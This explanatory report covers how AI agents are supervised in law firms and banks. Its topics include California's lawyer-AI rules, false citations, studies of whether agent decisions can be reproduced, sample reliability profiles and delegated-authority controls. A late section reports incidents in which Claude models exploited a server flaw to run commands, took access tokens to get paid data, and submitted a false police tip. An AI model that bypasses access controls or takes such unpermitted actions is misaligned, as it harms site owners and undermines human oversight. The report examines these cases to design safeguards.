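A more practical test is whether an error would be visible in the finished work. A lawyer who looks up an invented case will discover that it doesn't exist. But if the agent overlooked a decision that defeats the client's argument, the brief may be badly wrong even if every citation is accurate. Morris gives a similar example of a system that produces accurate text but omits a decisive record.

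To catch omissions, the lawyer needs to see some of the agent's intermediate work. The agent can keep a list of its searches and of the material it set aside, and the lawyer can repeat the important searches and read a random sample of that material. Suppose the agent marks 9,500 of 10,000 documents as irrelevant. If 1% of those 9,500 are relevant, a random sample of 300 of them has about a 95% chance of including at least one relevant document.

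The State Bar of California revised its proposal in June. The revised version, *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), would require lawyers to exercise professional judgment over "all aspects" of using the technology, including inputs and outputs. Morris objects that this could extend to hidden computations that no lawyer can inspect. A second comment period ended on 6 August, and the State Bar's *Public Comment* page now lists another, which closes on 12 January 2027. No change can take effect unless the state's Supreme Court adopts it, according to the State Bar's *Board Recommends NextGen Uniform Bar Exam*.

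### California's new law

The legislature settled part of the dispute while the bar was still consulting. On 30 September 2026 California's governor signed Senate Bill 574, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), contains two standards of checking.

Lawyers must take "reasonable steps" to verify the accuracy of AI output and correct errors. For court papers, a lawyer responsible for the filing must personally verify every citation, whether it came from AI, a colleague or an old brief. Mondaq's *California Enacts Rules Governing Lawyers’ Use Of Generative AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, concludes that the responsible lawyer probably can't rely only on someone else's check. It also suggests that verification may involve confirming that the authority exists, is still good law and supports the lawyer's point.

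This division makes sense for agents. A false citation is easy to detect and can do serious harm, so a fixed rule is worth the little effort it takes. Other output varies too much for a single procedure.

The law prohibits lawyers from delegating "the practice of law" to generative AI but defines neither delegation nor the practice of law. It also requires lawyers to disclose their use of AI "for all documents submitted to the court", which could mean only the documents that AI helped to prepare, or every document from a lawyer who uses AI at all. Arnold & Porter's *California's New AI Law* (2026) raises the problem of summaries that feed into filings. If an agent summarises 2,000 emails and a lawyer bases a statement of fact on the summary, it is unclear how many of the emails the lawyer must read.

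A lawyer who breaks the citation rule usually gets a chance to correct the mistake. An opponent who wants the court to impose a penalty must first serve the request on the lawyer, who then has 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing. If the court does impose a penalty, the firm normally shares responsibility, so it has a reason to build checks into its systems rather than rely on each lawyer's diligence.

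### False citations in court

Courts have punished false citations severely. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a federal case in New York, 14 of 60 cited cases did not exist. After the lawyer had repeatedly filed false citations, the judge entered a default judgment, so the client lost without a decision on the merits. The judge later awarded legal fees to the other side. Much of the harm fell on the client, although only the lawyer could have prevented the error.

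An Illinois court imposed sanctions of $50,000 and $10,000 over a brief that several lawyers had seen before filing. More readers don't help much if each assumes someone else has looked up the cases. A profile should therefore name the lawyer who checks the citations and require a record of the check.

A brief can also attribute invented quotations to real cases. *California's New AI Law* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Benesch, mentions a California brief in which 21 of 23 quotations were invented. A lawyer or program that checked only whether each case existed could have missed this, so someone has to look for each quotation in the judgment itself.

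Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps the best-known database of court decisions about material AI invented. According to Benesch, a California Assembly committee considering the new law cited a researcher's catalogue of 1,641 such decisions, probably Charlotin's.

Nobody can calculate an error rate from that number, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. If there were a million, 1,641 bad ones would be about 0.16%, and if there were ten million, about 0.016%. The number of bad filings is also unknown. The catalogue leaves out errors that nobody noticed, errors that lawyers corrected before a judge ruled on them, and omissions, which leave no false citation to find. Many of the decisions involve people who represented themselves, so they are weak evidence about law firms. Even if the tools are improving, the total may rise because more people use AI or opponents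 look harder for mistakes.

### Accuracy of legal AI tools

Controlled tests are better evidence of error rates because every system gets the same questions, and they also allow a comparison with lawyers. In October 2025, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, published results on about 200 legal research questions. Three specialised products and ChatGPT scored between 74% and 78% overall, while lawyers working without AI scored 69%. Models have improved a great deal since this test and the Stanford study, so neither gives a good estimate of current error rates. Still, the comparison is evidence that a human answer isn't automatically safer. Looking up the agent's sources tests the answer itself, while a lawyer who redoes the research from memory may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

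A long document can also have a high risk of error even when the average error rate is low. If one citation in 100 is false and a brief contains 30, the chance that the brief has at least one false citation is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%.

The approval threshold from earlier gives a rough idea of when checking pays. If a lawyer charges $300 an hour and needs six minutes for each citation, a check costs $30. If it catches 95% of false citations, it pays for itself whenever a false citation would cost more than

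$30 / (0.95 × 0.01) ≈ $3,158.

The smaller Illinois sanction was more than three times that.

Now suppose a better tool gets only one citation in 1,000 wrong. The threshold rises to about $31,579, so a firm that expected a $10,000 penalty would save money by not checking. An approach based on risk could then let the firm skip the check, but California's fixed rule would still require it. The firm's calculation leaves out the client who might lose the case, the opponent who pays to investigate a nonexistent judgment, and the judge who might rely on it. A fixed rule protects those people without requiring the firm to put a price on their losses, although it will eventually require some checks that find almost nothing.

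Software could make those checks faster. A program can confirm that a case is in a legal database and that a quotation matches the judgment word for word. It is less reliable at deciding whether the judgment supports the argument, so the lawyer's time is best spent checking that.

### Garfield.Law

A regulator can approve automated legal work by restricting the task. In 2025, for example, the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates most law firms in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm it had approved to provide legal services through AI. The firm's system helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. It can write to a debtor, prepare the claim and guide the business as far as a trial.

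The regulator's conditions for Garfield.Law address several of the duties that concern American bars. The client has to approve each step, named solicitors remain accountable for the system's work, and the firm must carry insurance. The system can't propose case law, because the regulator considered the risk of invented cases too high. An American firm that does let an agent find cases has to verify each one.

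That is possible because a simple debt claim depends mostly on facts such as the amount, the due date and whether the customer received the goods. Ordinary software can calculate the interest and compare the claim with the invoice. The same restriction would make an agent nearly useless in an appeal, where the argument relies on earlier decisions.

The firm planned to have a solicitor check every output at first and only a sample later. A first reminder letter costs £2, which would buy 48 seconds of a solicitor's time at £150 an hour, so checking every output could make the service too expensive for the small debts it is meant to recover. Sampling suits reminder letters, because a business can correct a mistake with a second letter. Sampling is riskier for court claims, because a court may enter a judgment against a debtor who ignores a mistaken claim.

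### A sample profile

This profile is for a California firm that handles civil disputes. It places the agent at tier T2, with an operating domain of research, document review and drafting for existing clients in the state's courts. Client intake needs a separate profile because an intake agent does both customer support and legal work.

| Part | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed alone | Search approved legal databases and read the files of one matter at a time | The State Bar of California warns that agents may disclose information across matters |
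| Allowed alone | Sort documents and draft research notes, with a list of searches and of material set aside | The lawyer can look for omissions without repeating all the work |
| Allowed alone | Draft letters and court papers, with a link to the source of every citation and quotation | Links make each check quicker |
| Needs approval | Any message to a client, witness or opponent | It may contain advice or confidential information, and the firm can't take it back |
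| Needs approval | Adding or changing a court deadline | The firm may notice a wrong date only after it has passed |
| Needs approval | Finalising a court paper, after a named lawyer has opened every cited authority and recorded the check | California law requires personal verification, and in the Illinois case several lawyers saw the brief without preventing the error |
| Prohibited | Filing documents or communicating with a court; a person files the approved paper | The State Bar of California forbids autonomous filing |
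| Prohibited | Negotiating, choosing a strategy or advising a client | The Alabama State Bar tells lawyers never to delegate judgment, negotiation or strategy |
| Prohibited | Sending client information to any system the firm hasn't approved | California law requires restricted access |
| Floor | No access to another matter's files in 300 varied test runs | A fault that occurs in 1% of runs would probably appear |
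| Floor | No invented case or altered quotation in 300 test citations | The same calculation applies, and passing doesn't replace the lawyer's check |
| Escalation trigger | The agent finds an authority that contradicts the client's argument | The lawyer may have to tell the court about it and change the strategy |
| Escalation trigger | A source is missing, or two sources conflict | The agent might otherwise fill the gap with a guess |
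| Escalation trigger | A document appears to involve another client or contains instructions to the agent | The first may be a conflict of interest, and the second may be an attempt to manipulate the agent |

Good test results would justify relaxing some of these rules but not others. A lawyer can sample fewer of the documents an agent sets aside if it has sorted them accurately in case after case. But a California lawyer must still verify every citation in the next brief, even if the agent has handled 10,000 test citations without an error.

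## What do financial regulators expect of firms that use agents?

Financial regulators expect a firm to control what its agents do and to keep enough evidence to explain their decisions, because regulators may ask about a decision months after an agent made it. Few of these expectations are rules written for agents, and most are guidance backed by older laws on lending, financial crime and the treatment of customers.

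### Which expectations are binding

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national regulators but can't impose duties on them or on firms. FINRA oversees brokerage firms in the United States, and three federal agencies supervise the country's banks. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how British financial firms treat their customers. The Bank of Thailand and the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) are central banks that also supervise financial firms.

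| Body and document | What it expects | Does it bind firms? |
|---|---|---|
| FSB, final sound practices, October 2026 | Clear, risk-based triggers for human approval, and closer oversight of riskier uses | No |
| FINRA, 2026 oversight report, December 2025 | Consider where a person must be involved, restrict what agents can do, and track their actions | The report adds no duties, but FINRA's existing rules apply |
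| US banking agencies, SR 26-2, April 2026 | Nothing specific, because it leaves out generative and agentic AI | No, it is guidance |
| FCA, good-practice paper, 19 October 2026 | Meaningful human oversight, tests of how customers fare, and clear routes for escalation | The paper adds no rules, but existing ones apply |
| MAS, guidelines proposed in November 2025 | List every use of AI, including agents, assess its risk and match the controls to it | MAS guidelines carry no penalties, but MAS considers them when it assesses a firm |
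| Bank of Thailand, guidelines of 2025 | Match the degree of human involvement to the risk | Supervisory guidance |
| European Union, AI Act | Human oversight, record-keeping and risk management for AI that scores people's creditworthiness | Yes, from December 2027 |

SR 26-2 revises the American agencies' guidance on *model risk*, the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or that people misuse. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, notes that the revised guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. If an agent reads a loan applicant's payslips and passes her income to a statistical credit model, the guidance covers the credit model but not the agent, although a misread payslip can change the score as much as a fault in the model.

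Under US lending rules, a bank that refuses an applicant must give her the specific reasons, or tell her how to get them, whether a person or an agent made the decision. It must also keep the records of a consumer application for 25 months.

The EU's AI Act treats software that assesses the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk. The firm using it must assign trained people with the authority to oversee it and must keep its logs. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027. The high-risk category doesn't cover software that detects fraud or assesses loans to companies, so a bank that uses one agent for both personal and business loans would have these duties only for the personal ones.

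European data protection law already restricts automated decisions. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A bank therefore can't avoid these restrictions by having a clerk confirm whatever the score implies.

Britain relies on existing rules, such as the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The FCA's October paper gives examples of good and weak practice under those rules. According to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026), some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding who was accountable for them, and their staff had no clear way to escalate problems. Other firms assumed that customers understood what the AI wrote. One firm did better by testing AI-revised complaint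 replies on a sample of consumers before using them.

### The end of the "synthetic employee"

The FSB published a draft of its guidance in June 2026 and the final version on 15 October. The draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), set out 12 practices and already covered agents in some detail. It suggested giving each agent its own identifier and only the permissions it needs. It also suggested that one or two people approve payments above a certain value, and that agents have no direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to carry out each transfer.

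In the draft, the FSB also told firms to adapt their human resources processes to treat agents as "synthetic employees". CNA reports that the FSB replaced this advice in the final version with a warning that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

The change is sensible. Some habits from managing staff do carry over, such as giving a newcomer few powers at first. But a clerk who has handled 500 routine payments well will probably hesitate over a strange one, while an agent with the same record may process it like the others. An agent can also change faster than a person, so an annual appraisal would come too late to catch the change. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes another warning from the final report, that an agent's abilities can change when it receives new tools or prompts.

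In the final version, the FSB also calls for clear, risk-based triggers for human approval. It doesn't say what the triggers should be, so a bank could set the threshold for payments at $500 or $5 million and claim to follow the guidance either way.

### Prescribed controls or principles

Banks mostly want to keep that freedom. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), which represents large banks and other financial firms, replied to the draft in July. It asked the FSB to stay with principles and not let the FSB's practices and case studies become requirements (GFMA, 2026).

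The law firm Skadden expects the Financial Stability Board's draft practices to influence supervisors even though they create no new standard, and advises firms to compare their own arrangements with them (*The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026). One case study in the draft describes a bank that postponed a machine-learning model for trading because it didn't consistently beat the bank's existing model and was harder to assess. That was reasonable for that bank, but if an examiner treated it as the norm, another bank might have to justify using a model that performed equally well at half the cost.

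Detailed rules can also become obsolete. A language model has a *temperature* setting that controls how much chance affects its choice of words, and setting it to zero makes its answers easier to repeat. A regulator that wanted repeatable decisions might once have required a temperature of zero. But when Han tried to set the temperature for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's service rejected the request because the company had withdrawn the setting, so a bank using that model couldn't have followed such a rule.

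The FCA's findings support specific rules. The British firms that deployed AI without clear accountability did so even though they were already subject to broad principles. Specific rules are also easier to inspect. An examiner can establish in an afternoon whether a bank requires approval for payments above $10,000, but may need weeks to judge whether its oversight is "meaningful". GFMA's preference for broad principles is unsurprising, since it represents firms that would have to pay for any required controls.

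The case for prescribing what firms must record is stronger than the case for prescribing when an agent must ask a person for approval. Suitable approval thresholds depend on a firm's error rates, losses and reviewers, and a firm that chooses badly can correct them the next month, but it can't go back and save records it didn't keep. The AI Act comes close to this division, since it requires logs and human oversight but sets no amount above which a person must approve a loan. MAS's SAFR design likewise combines a fixed audit log with rules that each bank writes for itself.

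### Why finance asks for reconstruction

An outsider can check far less of a letter refusing a loan than of a legal brief, where they can look up the cited cases. Whether the refusal was right depends on the applicant's data and the bank's rules at the time, and on what the agent did with them. Han gives the example of a federal examiner who asks six months later exactly why a bank's agent rejected a commercial loan. The examiner needs evidence of why the agent made that decision (*explainability*) and a way to reconstruct the process that produced it (*reproducibility*).

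To show how an agent reached a decision, a bank needs records that the model didn't write, such as the data the model received and the replies from other software. Many models write out their reasoning as they work, but they may reach the answer in some other way. In a reply to the FSB's draft, MSP Advisory proposed treating such reasoning as "unverified self-report", which can help an investigator find a problem but can't prove how the system reached its decision.

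Han defines the *verifiability gap* as the shortfall between the verification a decision requires and the verification the saved evidence allows, which is zero if the evidence is sufficient. The requirement grows with the agent's authority, so an agent that refuses loans needs better records than one that summarises applications for a loan officer. The requirement also depends on who is asking, what standard of proof applies and how much time has passed. A refused applicant may need only the reason, while an examiner may want to test whether the stated reason was the real one.

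Several agents working in sequence can widen the gap. Suppose one agent collects an applicant's records, a second writes a risk summary and a third decides on the application. If the second leaves out that her income comes from seasonal work, the third can't take it into account. The third agent's explanation may then accurately reflect the summary while giving a poor picture of the applicant. An auditor can't find where the fact was lost unless the bank also saved the first agent's output.

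A year-old decision is as easy to reconstruct as a week-old one if the model, tools and rules have stayed the same. But if the vendor replaced the model yesterday, the bank may be unable to reconstruct even last week's decisions for an audit today. Han therefore recommends that firms renew an agent's authority after each material change, as well as on fixed dates. An Agent Reliability Profile would have the same effect because it lapses when such a change occurs.

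### Four tests of whether a decision can be repeated

Han ran four studies. The first two used 32 invented cases, eight each in lending, trading, money laundering and the rebalancing of investment portfolios.

The first study tested what happens when a vendor updates its model. Han ran the same 32 cases three times each, with unchanged instructions, on four releases of Claude Opus that spanned 185 days. The second release reached the same usual decision as the first in every case. Agreement with the first release then fell to 29 of 32 cases (90.6%). Every changed decision became more cautious, for example "hold" instead of "buy". The third and fourth releases differed from the first in different cases, so a bank that listed the affected decisions after one update couldn't have relied on that list after the next.

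The newer decisions may have been better, but an auditor wants to know what the bank did at the time. Decisions were much easier to reproduce on the same version, where Claude Opus 5 gave its usual decision in 959 of 960 runs. In the other run, it referred a loan it normally approved and gave a defensible reason based on one late payment. Han treats this as proof that exact repetition isn't guaranteed, not as an estimate of how often it fails.

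In the second study, Han used the same model throughout and changed only the number of agents working on each case. With the temperature at zero, a single agent repeated its decisions every time, and so did a group of ten. But the single agent and the group reached the same decision on only 16 of the 32 cases. A bank that splits one agent's work among ten may change its lending policy without meaning to, even though each version looks consistent in testing.

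Han then ran the same small open model, Llama 3.2, without fixing the temperature:

| Number of agents | Runs that matched the usual decision | How well decisions differed between cases (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 0.32 |
| 5 | 75% | 0.34 |
| 10 | 79% | 0.37 |
| 40 | 88% | 0.09 |

The last column is 0 if the system gives every case of the same kind the same answer, and 1 if it spreads its answers evenly. With 40 agents, the system had nearly stopped telling cases apart, which is the only reason its consistency seems to recover. It escalated all eight money-laundering cases, though at first it had cleared some of them.

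The third study used real credit records but no agent. Han fitted a simple statistical model to 5,808 records of applicants for home-equity credit, then refitted it to 7,745 records without changing the code or the cut-offs. The two versions ranked good and bad risks almost equally well on 1,937 other applications, scoring 0.7901 and 0.7899 on the usual measure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A bank that compared only these scores would have seen no cause for concern.

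But 23 applications, or about 1.2%, received a different decision. In case 2270, the first version gave a risk score of 0.5580, just above the cut-off of 0.55, and refused the loan. The refreshed version gave 0.5488 and referred the application for a closer look. If the bank had kept only the new version, an auditor who reran the case would find a referral where the file recorded a refusal, and the new version's reasons wouldn't explain that refusal.

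All 23 applications began within 0.0161 of a cut-off, so a bank could identify in advance the decisions most likely to change when the model is refreshed. Saving the old version also takes little storage, because a model of this kind is a small file. When Han reran the saved first version, it reproduced the refusal exactly, and changing one fact at a time confirmed the stated reasons. A bank can't do this with a model that runs only on a vendor's computers, because the vendor can withdraw the old version.

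In the fourth study, Han gave small Llama models 32 of those credit applications, of which the original credit model had refused 12, referred 10 and approved 10. One set-up produced the same decisions and the same written record in every run, but it approved all 32 applications. A bank that tested only for consistency would have given it a perfect score. With 50 agents, one model refused 30 of the 32, while a slightly larger one referred 30.

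### What the four studies leave open

None of this took place in a bank, and 32 cases can't show how often real lenders would fail an audit. The Llama models in the second and fourth studies are far weaker than those a bank would probably use. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger commercial model, distinguished between cases better at first but also lost much of this ability as Han added agents. Adding agents also changed other things, such as how much text each agent had to read, so the number of agents may not have caused the decline. The 12 refusals in the fourth study came from another model, not from a lender or from borrowers who failed to repay.

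Han also measured only whether the systems repeated their results. The studies don't measure how faithful an agent's explanations are, although that is half of the verifiability gap, and they don't quantify the gap for any decision.

It is also unclear whether a regulator would insist on an exact rerun. A human loan officer might decide the same application differently on another day, and banks have long justified such decisions with a file of the evidence, the policy and the officer's reasons. A similar file may be enough for an agent, provided software saved the evidence as the agent used it.

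The studies give a bank a good reason to separate the agent's work from the credit decision. The agent can collect payslips and flag missing documents, while a saved credit model and written rules determine the result. If an applicant challenges a refusal, the bank can rerun the decision exactly and compare the income figure with the payslip, without repeating every step the agent took. Where the agent has to use judgment, the bank can save the agent's inputs, tool results and intermediate work, run a model on its own computers, or leave the decision to a person.

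Another reason for regulators to care about suppliers is that lenders share them. Han examined US mortgage filings from six states, covering 24.4 million applications to 4,487 institutions between 2019 and 2023. In every year, two systems evaluated 78% to 90% of the applications that software assessed. If lenders came to depend on one vendor's agent in the same way, a single update could leave many of them unable to reconstruct past decisions. The filings contain no evidence that such a failure has happened.

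### A sample profile for financial-crime alerts

Banks use software to flag transactions, such as a series of cash deposits just below a reporting limit, that might involve money laundering or other crimes. An analyst looks into each alert and closes it if there is an innocent explanation. Otherwise the bank opens a case and may have to send the authorities a suspicious activity report.

Much of this work is collecting account histories and customer records, which an agent can do quickly. Hsu and colleagues include such an agent among their sample Agent Reliability Profiles and leave closing a case and filing a report to a person.

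If the agent wrongly closes a case, probably nobody will complain, because the criminal has no reason to and the bank may lose nothing. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either. If 100 of 10,000 alerts are truly suspicious, an agent that closed every alert would be right 99% of the time but miss all 100 suspicious ones.

A wrong report puts an innocent customer under suspicion, and the bank can't take back what it has told the authorities. In the United States, the bank must not tell the customer about the report, so the person who could best explain the transactions doesn't get the chance. Someone with authority at the bank should therefore decide whether the evidence justifies a report.

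The agent is still useful when people make these decisions. Suppose an analyst takes 30 minutes to investigate an alert alone, but six minutes when the agent has assembled the file. For 10,000 alerts, the analysts' time falls from 5,000 hours to 1,000.

The profile below keeps Hsu and colleagues' division. The other rules and the numbers are starting points based on the guidance and evidence above. The profile places the agent at tier T2, where a person approves every material action. The operating domain is alerts about retail customers' accounts at one American bank. Unlike the profiles for the shop and the law firm, this one has a row for records, because a bank may have to reconstruct its decisions.

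| Part | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed alone | Read the alert and the records of the customers and accounts connected to it | The FSB's draft recommended giving agents the fewest permissions they need |
| Allowed alone | Search approved sanctions lists and news sources, and draft a summary that links each fact to its source | The analyst can check the facts without repeating the search |
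| Allowed alone | Recommend closing or escalating an alert, or move it up the queue | An analyst can easily reverse either step |
| Needs approval | Closing an alert or a case | A wrong closure is unlikely to produce a complaint |
| Needs approval | Asking the customer for information | A careless question could reveal the investigation |
| Prohibited | Filing a suspicious activity report; a person decides and files | A report has legal effect, and the bank can't undo it |
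| Prohibited | Telling anyone outside the investigation about a report | US law makes these reports confidential |
| Prohibited | Changing the rules that generate alerts | The agent could hide suspicious activity by suppressing future alerts |
| Floor | No attempt to close a case, file a report or contact a customer without permission in 300 varied test runs | A fault that occurs in 1% of runs would probably appear |
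| Floor | No recommendation to close any of 300 test alerts that experts consider clearly suspicious | Overall accuracy hides missed crimes |
| Floor | Recommend closing at least half of a set of clearly harmless test alerts | Without this rule, an agent that escalated everything would pass |
| Escalation trigger | A possible sanctions match or link to terrorism | The bank may have to act immediately |
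| Escalation trigger | A record is missing, a tool fails or two sources conflict | The agent might otherwise fill the gap with a guess |
| Escalation trigger | The alert has waited ten days for a decision | A US bank generally has 30 days to report after it detects grounds for suspicion |
| Records | Save the data, tool results, model version, rules, each agent's output and the analyst's reasons | A later version of the model may not reach the same recommendation |

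A bank could later consider letting the agent close low-scoring alerts by itself, which would move it to tier T3. Auditing a random sample of the closed alerts would be weak evidence that this was safe. Suppose the agent closes all 9,900 harmless alerts but also half of the 100 suspicious ones. A random sample of 300 closed alerts would include none of those 50 mistakes about 22% of the time. Testing the agent on alerts that the bank already knows to be suspicious would quickly expose such a failure. But those alerts come from crimes that analysts recognised, so the test can't measure how well the agent handles the kinds of crime they missed.

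## Should supervision follow the sector or the action?

The sample profiles for the shop, the law firm and the bank each belong to one sector, but many of their rules depend on the action. For example, under all three, the agent can read certain records on its own, but a person must approve its more consequential steps. The choice between sector and action matters when one agent works across sectors, or when a sector's law conflicts with a general rule about an action. Some limits may also need to be the same everywhere.

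### The case for the sector

The sector determines what counts as a mistake. If a shop's agent tells a customer with a broken kettle that she has a strong claim, that is good service as long as the warranty covers the kettle. If a law firm's agent writes the same sentence to a visitor who has described her dismissal, it may be giving legal advice without a licence. Both agents sent a message, so a rule about messages can't distinguish the two cases. The sector also determines who can approve the message, since a shop assistant can authorise a refund but not legal advice.

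Tang, Liu and colleagues give a similar example from finance in *Context Is Not Authority* (2026). A correctly sourced note about investment risk can become personal advice if the agent sends it just after the customer describes her portfolio. They argue that each financial domain needs its own list of required evidence and forbidden effects. For example, a broker's recommendation needs a check that it suits the customer, while a quote for an option needs fresh market data.

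The sector alone is too coarse a guide to how closely an agent should be supervised. A law firm may have one agent that sorts documents and another that drafts court papers. If the firm supervises both as closely as the court papers require, its lawyers will spend much of their time checking the sorting.

### The case for the action

An agent that only reads is usually safer than one that changes something, whatever the industry. Hsu and colleagues compare a read-only agent that runs without any human involvement with an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for a person to approve with one click. Judged by their actions alone, the read-only agent is less risky. It can only reach a wrong conclusion, which someone else would have to act on, whereas one careless click can send money that the bank can't recover.

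Limits on actions are also easier to enforce. A payment system receives a request with an amount and an account number, and can refuse it. Advice doesn't arrive as a separate request that software could block. The Agent Reliability Profile's twelve action classes describe steps that occur in many industries, so a shop and a bank could use the same control to stop an agent from changing its own permissions.

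Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that access to sensitive data can make even a read-only agent much riskier. Actions that are harmless on their own can also cause harm together. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, describes an agent that reads confidential content and later, in the same session, sends a message outside the company. This can leak the content even if the firm permits each step, so the software has to keep track of what the agent has already read.

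### The case for limits that apply everywhere

Limits based on the sector or the action work best if the agent stops when it reaches one. An agent that looks for ways around its limits is dangerous in any setting, and the firm can't list every workaround in advance.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude models taking actions they should not have taken on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that Anthropic classes most of the behaviour as "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping.

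Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a test in which Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool. It found a flaw in a script on the university's server, used the flaw to run commands there, and finished its calculations. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 took working access tokens from a settings file that a local government's property map sends to browsers. It then queried the map's server directly for data that normally requires a fee.

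The property map is good evidence for a uniform limit. Claude only read public data, which an action-based rule would treat as one of the safest things an agent can do. But it got around the access control, which would be just as wrong in a bank or a law firm.

Other cases support limits on actions instead. Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages, and the model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. In a separate test, the same model was told to stop before the final submission but submitted several times because it expected another confirmation page. The model was not evading a restriction in either case, so a rule against workarounds would not have prevented these errors, but software that blocked form submissions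 would have.

Anthropic thinks the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. The police tip went to spam and never reached investigators, but Anthropic took ten weeks to discover that it had been sent. The company is changing its training to make this behaviour less likely, and it has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It needs both measures because training can't guarantee that a model will stop, and agents that have to work online can't be cut off from the internet.

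Microsoft proposed a uniform rule in September 2026, in a draft code of conduct for its own models. If completing a task would break the code, the model must fail the task (Digital Trends, *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*). The model must also treat any violation as a failure, even if it completes the task (The Indian Express, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*). Companies that use the models can customise their behaviour but can't override the requirements for human control (Help Net Security, *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models*, 2026). When Microsoft published the draft, it had not yet trained any model on it. A revised version is due to guide development from 2027, so there are no results yet to show how well the rule works.

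Such a rule also needs a definition of a workaround. Nobody would object if the agent retried a refund after a shop's system timed out, but if it splits a large refund into smaller ones after the system rejects it, it has evaded a decision. One test is whether somebody put the obstacle there on purpose, but the agent must also not use access that nobody meant to give it. The university's error was probably an accident, and running commands on its server was still wrong.

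### A disputed charge at a bank

Suppose a customer tells a bank's support agent that she doesn't recognise an $80 card payment. The agent looks up the payment, opens a dispute and arranges for the bank to credit her account while it investigates. This conversation could involve several uses on Hsu and colleagues' list, including servicing chat, dispute resolution and chargeback processing, in which the bank tries to recover the money from the merchant's side.

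A rule based on the action might require a person to approve every credit to a customer's account, because credits move money. If approvals take too long, a US bank could break the law, since Regulation E generally requires it to credit the customer provisionally when it can't finish investigating a reported error within ten business days. It would be better to let the agent issue small credits when Regulation E clearly requires them, and give human reviewers a deadline for the rest.

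Permission to open the dispute does not include permission to issue the credit. Tang and colleagues describe systems that confuse two such steps, for example by reserving money for a trade and later treating the reservation as approval to place the order. Before the credit is issued, the bank's software should check it separately, using the current state of the account.

### Authority shared by the whole chain

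The support agent may pass the credit to a payments agent that has power over every account. This creates a risk that security researchers call the *confused deputy*, in which a program with broad powers misuses them on behalf of someone who lacks them. Tallam addresses it by giving an agent only the authority that every party in the chain of delegation shares:

A = A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

Here A₁ to Aₙ are each party's unexpired permissions, and ∩ keeps only the permissions found in every set. Passing a task along can therefore remove permissions but never add any. The rule would have stopped the Melbourne assistant from cancelling another gym member's place, because its user had no right to cancel it.

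The following example uses invented permissions for the bank.

| Action | Customer | Support agent | Payments agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read her own transactions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read another customer's transactions | No | Yes | Yes | Blocked |
| Move her savings to her current account | Yes | No | Yes | Blocked |
| Credit her with $80 of the bank's money | No | No | Yes | Blocked |

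The rule protects the other customer, but it also blocks the savings transfer and the credit, which the bank may want to allow. The bank can allow the transfer by giving the support agent permission to make it. The credit is harder, because no customer should be able to pay herself the bank's money. The support agent has to send a request to the disputes department, which then starts a new chain under its own authority.

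Longer chains block more legitimate work. Suppose each party has the permission that a legitimate task needs 95% of the time, and missing permissions are independent of each other. One party would block 5% of tasks, but a chain of four would block 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. At 500 legitimate requests a day, the chain would block about 93. Staff may then give every agent broad permissions to end complaints about blocked work, which would remove most of the protection.

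Tallam reduces this problem by allowing responses other than refusal. The software can pause an action, escalate it, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the request, defer it or roll it back. For the credit, it could let the agent prepare the payment and ask a person to release it. In tests of the core software, the shared authority was correct in every trial and each decision took only microseconds. Those tests don't measure how much useful work a live agent would lose, and Tallam leaves a full evaluation on live agents as the next step.

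### Noticing that the job has changed

Shared authority does little to make a law firm's intake agent safer, because Tallam's design governs an agent's actions but not its answers. Suppose a visitor says she was fired after reporting a safety fault and asks how long she has to sue. The agent finds a general time limit on the firm's website and answers "two years". If her kind of claim expires after six months, she may lose it by waiting. The agent used a permitted tool and copied an accurate sentence, but because she had described her own case, the general information became advice. Notifying a lawyer of every intake conversation, as the Oregon State Bar recommends, would help, though the lawyer may see the answer only after the visitor does.

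An agent that doesn't notice such a change keeps using the permissions and instructions for its previous job. The firm's test results no longer apply. Every runtime control may still let the agent's actions through, because no rule covers the new situation.

The boundary for supervision can be much narrower than a sector. Hsu and colleagues' sample agent for financial-crime alerts covers payments split to avoid reporting limits and money that moves rapidly between accounts, but its profile excludes complex networks of shell companies. An alert might begin with a few small deposits and turn out to involve such a network. The agent is still working for the same bank and its next action is still a recommendation, but nobody has tested it on this kind of case. It should stop and escalate, because if it recommends closing the alert, the analyst may trust it without evidence that it can judge such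 cases.

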